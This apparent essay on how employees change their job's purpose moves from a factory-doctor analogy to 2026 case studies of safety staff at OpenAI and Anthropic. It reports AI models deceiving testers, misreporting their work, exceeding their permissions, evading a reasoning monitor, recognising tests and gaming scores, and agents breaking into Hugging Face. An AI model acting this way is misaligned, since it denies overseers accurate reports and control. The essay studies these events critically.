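The social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that minorities could instead win people over by disagreeing consistently. In a 1969 experiment, he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were confederates. The other women said "green" about 8 per cent of the time when the confederates called every slide green, but only about 1 per cent of the time when the confederates called two thirds of the slides green. People may wonder what a consistent dissenter has noticed that they haven't.

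An 8 per cent shift is small, and a newcomer may lack the ally that each confederate had. In the meta-analysis *Minority Influence*, Wendy Wood and colleagues (1994) also found that minorities changed private and indirectly measured opinions more than public ones. This is a serious limitation for a role innovator, who needs a manager's consent and not just private agreement. A manager may privately begin to think that machine guards matter but still sign the same budget as last year.

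Robert Bray and colleagues (1982) compared the two strategies in *Social Influence by Group Members with Minority Opinions*. Both had some influence, but conforming first had more, at least in groups of men. However, these were short discussions among people who couldn't dismiss one another, so the result is weak evidence of what happens over two years in a factory.

Waiting has a risk that laboratory studies are too short to detect. After they were promoted, Schein's graduates adopted practices they had once condemned, so a doctor who conforms for long enough may earn plenty of credit but no longer want to use it. Her silence also confirms the manager's idea of the job, and he may reasonably ask why she never mentioned prevention before.

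She can partly avoid this by conforming on everything except the mission. She can keep the clinic's hours, dress as a doctor, treat patients well and report to the manager the way he prefers, while saying from her first month that most of the injuries are preventable. She then earns credit without hiding her view.

### Working for change as a loyal member

Some people keep up this combination for years. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully (1995) called people "tempered radicals" if they are committed to their organization and also to a cause or community that is at odds with its dominant culture. A tempered radical wants to stay and to see the organization do well, so she isn't a rebel in Schein's sense.

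Meyerson and Scully described several tactics that tempered radicals use. They look for small wins, which are changes modest enough to succeed and concrete enough for others to notice. They learn to describe their aims in terms the organization values as well as in their own community's terms. They also keep in touch with people outside the organization who share their cause and will remind them of it. The doctor might get a guard fitted to the one press that injures somebody every fortnight, talk to the manager about lost working days, and have dinner once a month with doctors from other factories.

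Small wins are better suited to changing methods than purposes. The manager can treat each guard as sensible clinic business, and after ten guards he may still think that he employs a doctor to stitch wounds. To turn the guards into a new mission, the doctor eventually has to point out what they have in common and ask him to make it part of her job. With ten successes behind her, she will be in a much better position to ask than she was in her first week.

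The evidence for this approach comes mainly from people who live this way, including Meyerson and Scully themselves. Their accounts describe the life well but are poor evidence of how often the approach works, because people who gave up or left are harder to find. Meyerson and Scully warn that each side may suspect the tempered radical of hypocrisy. She may also keep postponing her cause until she has more power, and by then have adopted the views of the people who gave it to her.

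### Taking a job that nobody has held

British managers often move into newly created jobs. A newcomer to such a job has no predecessor to copy, and no colleagues have arranged their own work around an earlier purpose. If whoever created the job has already settled its mission, the newcomer still has to change that person's mind, but doesn't have to change the habits of a whole department.

*Structural Evolution Through Idiosyncratic Jobs* treats unusual individual jobs as a source of unplanned change. The organization learns by trial and error, and the jobs it keeps become its memory of what worked. This may leave the organization better adapted to its circumstances, but that is not guaranteed. The outcome depends partly on "benign opportunism", managers' creative attention to abilities as they emerge.

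This suggests that how an employer replaces the first holder of a job is a good test of whether a change of purpose has lasted. If the factory advertises for another doctor to prevent accidents, prevention has become the mission of the job. If it advertises for someone to treat injuries, the manager had probably tolerated the first doctor's inspections as a personal arrangement.

New jobs are also easy to abolish, because few other people depend on them yet. A doctor in an established clinic who fails to persuade anyone about prevention can go back to treating wounds, but someone in a new post may have no earlier duties to return to if its purpose falls out of favour.

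### How attempts fail

An attempt to change a job's purpose can appear to succeed when it has failed. Suppose the works manager announces at a staff meeting that the clinic is now about prevention. The staff applaud, but the doctor gets no time for inspections, no money for machine guards and no authority to stop a machine. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt structures because outsiders expect them, and keep them separate from the daily work. To find out whether this has happened, the doctor can check what she can now spend or stop that she couldn't before, and see how the manager responds the first time an inspection takes an hour from production.

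An attempt to change a job's purpose can also fail in a friendlier way, when the manager steers the newcomer back to improving methods. The manager admires the doctor's accident records and asks for a better form, then a monthly chart, then a talk to the other factories about the chart. He may be sincere, and because he rewards her at every stage, she may not notice that the machines are still unguarded. She can check for this by sorting her proposals by kind. Suppose she makes six proposals about treatment and four about prevention in a year, and the manager accepts five about treatment and none about prevention. He has accepted half her proposals, but none that would change the purpose of her job.

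The newcomer may also come to share the old purpose. This is the hardest failure for her to recognize because it feels like growing up. If she wrote down her view of the job when she arrived, she can look for things she would have objected to then and now defends. She may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as discovering that the factory tried guards five years ago and the workers took them off. But it is a warning sign if she can't name any fact or argument that changed her mind.

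Finally, the newcomer may become isolated or leave. In *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication*, Stanley Schachter (1951) planted a member in newly formed discussion clubs to disagree with everyone else. The others directed many remarks at him, and tended to reject him when asked whom they would keep in the group. In some clubs, those who rejected him began speaking to him less before the meeting ended. Argument is therefore a fairly healthy sign for the doctor. She should worry more if the foremen stop arguing with her and the engineers choose a new press without inviting her to the meeting.

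People who change their jobs may also be more willing to leave them. Ashforth and Saks found a link between loose induction and intentions to quit, but that link doesn't show that it was the innovators who wanted to leave. When a role innovator leaves, her employer can restore the old mission by hiring someone who accepts it.

### Reasons to leave the purpose alone

Some of these attempts should fail, because newcomers may misread the organization's mission. They know least about the organization in the months when its habits look strangest to them. The factory may already employ a safety engineer to make the machines safe. If the doctor takes up prevention without finding this out, they will both inspect the presses and leave the clinic unstaffed. Ogawa's survey gives some grounds for this worry, because the people who reported more role innovation were not the ones who had learned more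 about their jobs and organizations.

Even a newcomer who understands the mission perfectly has made an agreement that other people plan around. Cable and colleagues point out that organizations need employees to behave in specified ways to maintain continuity and control. Suppose that ten people depend on one another's work and that each has a one in twenty chance of redefining her job in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will do so is about 40 per cent, and the others may learn of it only when something they were counting on doesn't arrive. The doctor's colleagues, for example, might find out when a man with a crushed finger is left waiting outside a locked clinic while she looks at a lathe.

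Another question is who should decide the job's purpose. The works manager may be wrong about the clinic, but he answers to the owners and, in some matters, to the law. A doctor who quietly substitutes her own purpose isn't held accountable for it until something goes wrong. Being convinced she is right doesn't entitle her to decide, since people with bad ideas about their jobs are often just as convinced.

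These objections are weaker if the existing mission is harming people, or if those who assign the job benefit from keeping it narrow, as with the boss who told Schein's graduate to forget about the additive. They also apply more to some ways of changing a purpose than others. A doctor breaks an agreement by no longer seeing patients to inspect machines instead, but not by keeping the clinic open and asking the manager for an extra day a week.

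## What safety employees at AI companies have changed

AI companies employ people to reduce the risks of the systems they build, and these employees are often in much the same position as the factory doctor. They can choose many of their methods, but other people decide what their jobs are for. Executives usually set the company's strategy, which covers what to build, how fast, and on what conditions to train and release it.

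Many of these employees work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. The best-documented attempts to change this work come from the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. We can classify these attempts as we classified the doctor's changes, by asking what the people who assigned the job thought it was for before the change.

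We can learn little about newcomers from these attempts. Most were made by founders, executives, team leaders or large groups of staff, with more influence than a new hire. A new employee who persuades her team to run a better test rarely makes the news, and neither does one whose manager turns her down. Former employees can also criticize a company more freely than current ones, and companies choose which of their decisions to publicize. The public record therefore probably overrepresents departures and announcements compared with ordinary requests.

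### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

One change is clearly content innovation. Alignment researchers look for training methods that stop models from misbehaving. They propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) handed most of this work to AI agents. Its purpose stayed the same, so the people who assign the work would judge the agents by whether they achieved that purpose better than the existing approach.

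Chen Yueh-Han, the first author, did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program and had a co-author on Anthropic's staff. Chen probably didn't have to persuade the company of the idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent, built in the same programme, for correcting safety failures, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) followed a month later.

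The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test data. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again.

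The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect performance. If a model answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easy tests.

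For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' leading method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for closer study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the people closed 20 per cent. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $128, not counting the processors that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for a person who took the full eight hours.

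The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

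Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that many alignment tasks are hard to check, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by choosing failures that public tests can measure. They first published their work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

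That limit also matters for the classification. If a team began to study only the failures its agents could score, its purpose might gradually shift from making models safe to improving their scores, though at each stage the team would seem to be doing its usual job faster.

It's too early to say whether the method will last. In an early trial, one Claude model spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of a slightly more capable one. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues still plan research on such production models.

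### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Automating alignment research had been part of an earlier, more ambitious plan. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

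Pursuing this mission wasn't role innovation, however unusual the mission was, because OpenAI had given it to the team. The team's leaders had to get the company to supply what it had promised.

They had a good deal of authority at first, since Sutskever also sat on the board. In November 2023, he joined other directors in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than eleven months after announcing it.

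Leike gave his reasons in public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors.

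OpenAI described the change differently, saying it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to better integrate their work with everyone else's. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The small share of computing that OpenAI provided in the first year didn't strictly break its pledge, because it had promised an amount over four years and could still deliver most of it in the last two. But a team with a four-year deadline can't wait until the third year to start its experiments. Leike and Fortune both described a shortage, although their accounts may not be independent, because some of Fortune's sources could have been his colleagues. If they are right, OpenAI publicly adopted a mission without giving the team the means to pursue it, much like the works manager who announces that the clinic is now about prevention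 but provides no time for inspections.

Leike wanted more computing power for his team and more of the whole company's effort spent on safety, and he left OpenAI without getting either. The computing power would have helped his team do the job OpenAI had already assigned it. Shifting the company's effort would have changed OpenAI's strategy, which was beyond any one team's remit.

The team's method remained in use after its mandate ended. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar research, and Chen and colleagues cite his and Sutskever's 2023 announcement when they explain why companies may automate alignment research. A new employer could adopt the method without taking on any of OpenAI's promises.

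### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

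This commitment gave some safety work a new purpose. Presumably, the people who tested Anthropic's models had previously measured what the models could do and informed decision-makers. Under the policy, their results could oblige the company to stop. The company's leaders made this change of mission, so a tester who joined in 2024 and reported a dangerous result would have been doing the job as it was already defined.

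The commitment lasted about two years and five months, until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with outside review, plus an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Test results still matter because they go into reports that outsiders can read, but a bad result no longer triggers a pause in the way the first policy promised.

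Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If it slowed down to add protections while others didn't, it argued, less responsible companies could take the lead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense in these competitive conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

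One of the people behind the new version defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it was released. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this person takes "significant responsibility" for the change and describes pushing for it. This is unusually direct evidence that an individual influenced an AI company's strategy, in this case towards a looser commitment. The post also argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

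A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that it was a massive change to make Anthropic's commitment to pause conditional on others making equivalent commitments. The critic said the earlier text had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy if it had meant one.

The critic and the defender can both be right about the history. Suppose the factory has a rule that a press must stop whenever its guard is missing, and the works manager can repeal any rule. The rule applies unconditionally until he repeals it. The critic is right about what the rule required, and the defender is right that the company never gave up its power to change it. While the rule is in force, the doctor only has to show that the guard is missing to get the press stopped. After the manager repeals it, she has to persuade him to stop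 the press.

By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, which kept the same main sections. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company announced it would develop a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. On 30 November, nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January.

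Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that better protect its models against theft. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

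This was a change of strategy, but it didn't restore the mandate that safety staff had lost. Amodei chose the delay and can end it, whereas the first policy made a pause depend on what the company could show about its protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

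Staff may have privately influenced Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, but the company also faced plenty of outside pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. The delay also cost investors less than we might expect, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

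### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months earlier, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed the company's alignment tests. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, misreported what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

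The testers' findings apparently helped to stop a major product, but the testers didn't have to change the purpose of their jobs to do this. As with the factory doctor's empty clinic, we can ask whether the people who assign the job would be pleased with the result. Jain explained the decision to the press and defended the standard behind it, which suggests that finding reasons to hold back a model was already part of the job. A tester who reported the problems was giving a custodial response to a mission that included stopping a release. The effect on the company was large because the job came with authority.

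It's harder to establish who made the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides on protections for its most capable models. An internal committee makes recommendations, senior leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra identify only some of these people's contributions:

| Who | Usual part in such decisions | Known part in shelving the model |
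|---|---|---|
| Researchers who test models | Measure and report how a model behaves | Flagged the problems, according to press reports |
| Head of safety systems | Runs the company's safety systems work | Explained the decision publicly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends protections | Unclear |
| OpenAI's leadership | Accepts or rejects the recommendations | Unclear, though the company announced the decision as its own |
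| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the decisions | Unclear |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* credits researchers with flagging the behaviour, but it relies on the same Wall Street Journal report as Rai, so the two aren't independent sources. OpenAI's own later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the advisory group "may" review decisions of this sort, which leaves open whether the group considered this model. We also don't know whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing it. If everyone agreed, the decision is little evidence of how much power the safety staff have when executives disagree with them.

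OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Without these pressures, the same test results might have had less effect. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to go ahead, because Anthropic launched a rival model on the day of the announcement.

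OpenAI never released the model, but it kept the underlying model for further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only fifty days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, this time without internet access.

It's less certain that OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the standard that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that had kept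 GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI may still have applied the same standard, because the report doesn't compare the new model with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could have been much worse. OpenAI also says that it strengthened its monitoring, though thezvi doubts that this would be enough when it mattered most.

The changes to how OpenAI works may last longer than the hold on one model. In its November account, OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems in which it trains new ones. For the staff who carry them out, most of these are new methods for the same purpose. A review that can delay a model before employees use it does give safety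 staff a say earlier. But OpenAI published the account on 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders have had little chance to see what happens when a review delays something the company badly wants.

### The staff letter

Some employees have tried to influence strategy outside their jobs. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

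The employees who signed the letter ask for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but not for a slowdown yet. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, makes the request sound stronger. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the conditional request was part of the letter's appeal, because people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

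The number of signatories rose from 1,171 on one version of the page to more than 1,200. They included people with far more authority than a safety hire, such as Amodei and Kaplan at Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Leike, by then an Anthropic employee, also signed.

Signing didn't alter the methods or purpose of anyone's job, so none of Schein's three responses applies. An engineer who signed could go on making models more capable. The people who wrote the letter looked beyond their own employers because, they argued, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Even a chief executive who controls a company's strategy may therefore feel unable to change it. This argument is convenient for chief executives because it gives them a reason to support a general slowdown while their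 own companies carry on.

The letter's supporters held a range of opinions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of the comments they added to their signatures. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another AI company, wanted the companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

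OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. Gold reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment and Google hadn't responded before publication, although senior people at both had signed the letter. Endorsing the letter was easy for the companies because it didn't commit them to anything.

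Some later events went in the direction the letter asked for. In September, Amodei called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China. The White House then reached an accord with leading companies that encouraged outside evaluation, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful, but it isn't a way to slow AI development. By the end of November, Amodei was still only outlining possible legislation on the pace of development.

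We can't tell how much of this the letter caused. The Hugging Face attack alarmed governments and executives as well as staff, and the executives who acted afterwards had often signed the letter. The letter may have worked mainly by showing people how many of their colleagues agreed with them, which was the benefit Schulman saw in it. Employees who had kept their doubts to themselves could see that their chief scientist had signed.

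### Jacob Coxon's resignation

An employee who objects to a company's strategy can also resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He posted his reasons on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry.

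Coxon is the closest to a newcomer in these cases, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, which gives a model its basic knowledge and abilities, and was not a safety hire. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* counts his resignation among a series by safety-focused researchers, a description that fits his motives better than his job.

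Nothing public suggests that he tried to change the purpose of that job before he left, and it's hard to see how he could have. A pretraining researcher's mission is to help make models more capable, and he objected to the company doing that so fast. Anthropic could hire someone else to do the same work for the same purpose.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. The article reports that he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to cut corners. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes a financial motive for staying silent or speaking up less likely, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

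Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply is an exception to the rule that people speak freely only after they leave. But Hubinger was senior, and he defended his employer's intentions while criticising it. A new hire who wrote the same thing might not expect the same tolerance.

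The two men agreed about much of the danger but not about whether to keep working at Anthropic. Coxon wanted other employees to "call for different conditions", and suggested that slowing the race might take formal agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances. He acknowledged that his departure wouldn't slow it, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Amodei published his first essay on slowing the pace of AI later that month, and Anthropic's delay followed in November. Both were steps towards what Coxon wanted, but so was the staff letter Amodei had signed before Coxon resigned, so the timing doesn't show that the resignation made a difference.

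A resignation might still influence a company through the people it hopes to hire. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He has an interest in believing this, since it makes working for Anthropic a way to improve its competitors. But the same pressure could work on Anthropic. Coxon chose the company partly for its reputation for safety, and if enough candidates turned it down for the reasons he gave when he left, its executives would have to take notice.

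## Which kind of innovation a doubting safety hire needs

Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, although they agreed about much of the danger. For people deciding whether to take or keep a safety job at an AI company, asking what exactly worries them is more useful than asking how worried they are, which is where they often begin. The job may offer years of useful work to someone with a severe worry about the company's tests, but nothing that addresses a milder worry about its plans.

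### Stating the doubt as a claim

"I don't trust this company" is too vague to act on, so the doubter should write down a claim that could turn out to be false. Imagine a safety hire whose new job is to test whether a company's models can break into computers. She might make any of these claims:

- The safety methods are weak. A model that recognizes a test could hide its hacking skills and pass.
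- The safety job has the wrong purpose or too little authority. Her team reports its results after executives have fixed the release date, and nobody has to act on them.
- The company should not build, train or release what it plans to. For example, it should not train its next model until someone can show how to control it.

She can tell which kind of doubt she has by asking who would have to act differently to resolve it. Her own team could fix a weak test. Only the people who assign her job could change what her results are used for, and only executives could cancel the next model. If she thinks no company should train such a model, even her own executives can't resolve her doubt.

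One person may have several doubts. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. Both are doubts about strategy and extend well beyond Anthropic. His view that the document setting out how Claude should behave raises hard problems, which his background suits him to work on, is closer to a doubt about methods. Each doubt should be listed separately, because the remedy for one may not address another.

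People can also direct a doubt at the wrong thing. At work, it's easier to complain about a test than about the company's plans, so the tester may talk about her tests for months when it's the next model that bothers her.

### Imagining complete success

To find out which kind of innovation would help, she can imagine that each has succeeded completely and ask whether her claim would still be true. She should ignore the odds of success at this stage, because new employees naturally prefer changes they're able to make, and those changes might not remove her doubt even if they succeeded.

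| Her doubt | If content innovation succeeds completely | If role innovation succeeds completely |
|---|---|---|
| The methods are weak | Removed, because the tests now catch models that hide their skills | Remains, because her team can stop a release but can't tell when it should |
| The job has the wrong purpose or too little authority | Remains, because better results still arrive after the decision | Removed, because her job is now to decide whether a model is ready |
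| The company should not train its next model | Remains, because the company trains the model and tests it very well | Remains, unless her job gains a say in whether to train it |

A safety hire who doubts the methods therefore needs content innovation, while one who doubts the job needs role innovation. Someone with both doubts needs both, since authority is of little use to a tester who can't recognize a dangerous model.

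A safety hire who doubts the company's strategy may still doubt it after both kinds of innovation. A tester in this position is like the doctor at the lead battery factory, who could redefine her job as prevention but couldn't decide what the company sold. Changing the job can resolve the doubt only if the hire gains a say in the strategic decision they dispute. The power to delay a release, for example, wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to training the model at all. Executives can also withdraw that power later, as Anthropic's did when they dropped the company's commitment to pause.

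She has to leave the executives' response out of what counts as success, because whether better results would lead them to change their plans is a separate question. If she includes "and then the chief executive reads my results and cancels the model", every new test will seem to remove every doubt.

### What is left when the doubt is about strategy

If neither kind of innovation would remove her doubt, she can act with other employees, work on the problem from outside, leave, or not join at all.

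Employees have some power as a group because AI companies compete for them. Wiblin (2026), writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that encourages people to work on AI risk, argues that objections from staff and outsiders have achieved a lot for the effort put in. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear staff will conclude they work for the bad guys. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI issued clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns about its political activities.

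But changing a company's political activities is much easier than getting it to cancel a model. Wiblin's main example shows what pressure had achieved by early November 2026. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, only one court could order it, and the order would expire after 45 days. After heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that limited the powers of US states. But as Wiblin describes the planned changes, states still wouldn't be able to stop a company from training or deploying a model. He asked Anthropic's staff to keep objecting.

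Objecting may also be risky. Wiblin reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. 80,000 Hours (2026) says they were working on the problem that OpenAI's models were becoming impossible to monitor. The researchers say the company gave each of them a different, weak reason. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without explaining it, and the Wall Street Journal connected the firings to a leak investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether the three were fired for objecting, leaking or something else. Whatever the reason, a new hire with less standing would probably be more careful after hearing about the firings.

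Outside work includes jobs at government testing institutes and research non-profits, as well as journalism and lobbying. 80,000 Hours mentions two people who moved from OpenAI into such work. Jade Leung, once its governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers are also evidence that a few years at a company can help prepare someone for work elsewhere.

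Outsiders are also gaining access that used to require a job at an AI company. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators see what they are doing and test their models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, is more guarded about OpenAI, writing that it is allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". If this access grows, people who want to test the most capable models will have less need to work for the companies that make them.

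Leaving or declining the job ends a person's own contribution to a strategy she thinks is wrong. Her objection may still be right, since the company can train the model without her. Someone who leaves to change the strategy still needs a plan for what to do next.

### Whether better evidence can change strategy

Some people hope to influence strategy by improving methods. If the tester can show that a model is dangerous, executives may have to act on what she finds, even though she has no authority over them. She would then affect the company's strategy through content innovation.

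OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of this idea, because the company responded differently to two sets of findings about the same model. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI discovered that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers then found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When told that someone was reading the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

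OpenAI therefore acted when tests revealed a definite danger, but went ahead when testers reported that their tests could no longer settle whether a model was safe. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits this pattern because that model failed tests the company had already decided to apply. Two or three decisions can't establish a rule, especially as OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure at the time. But they suggest that a tester who can't tell whether a model is safe may be easy to overrule. If she invents a test that the model can't recognize, she may find the kind of definite fault that has stopped a release before.

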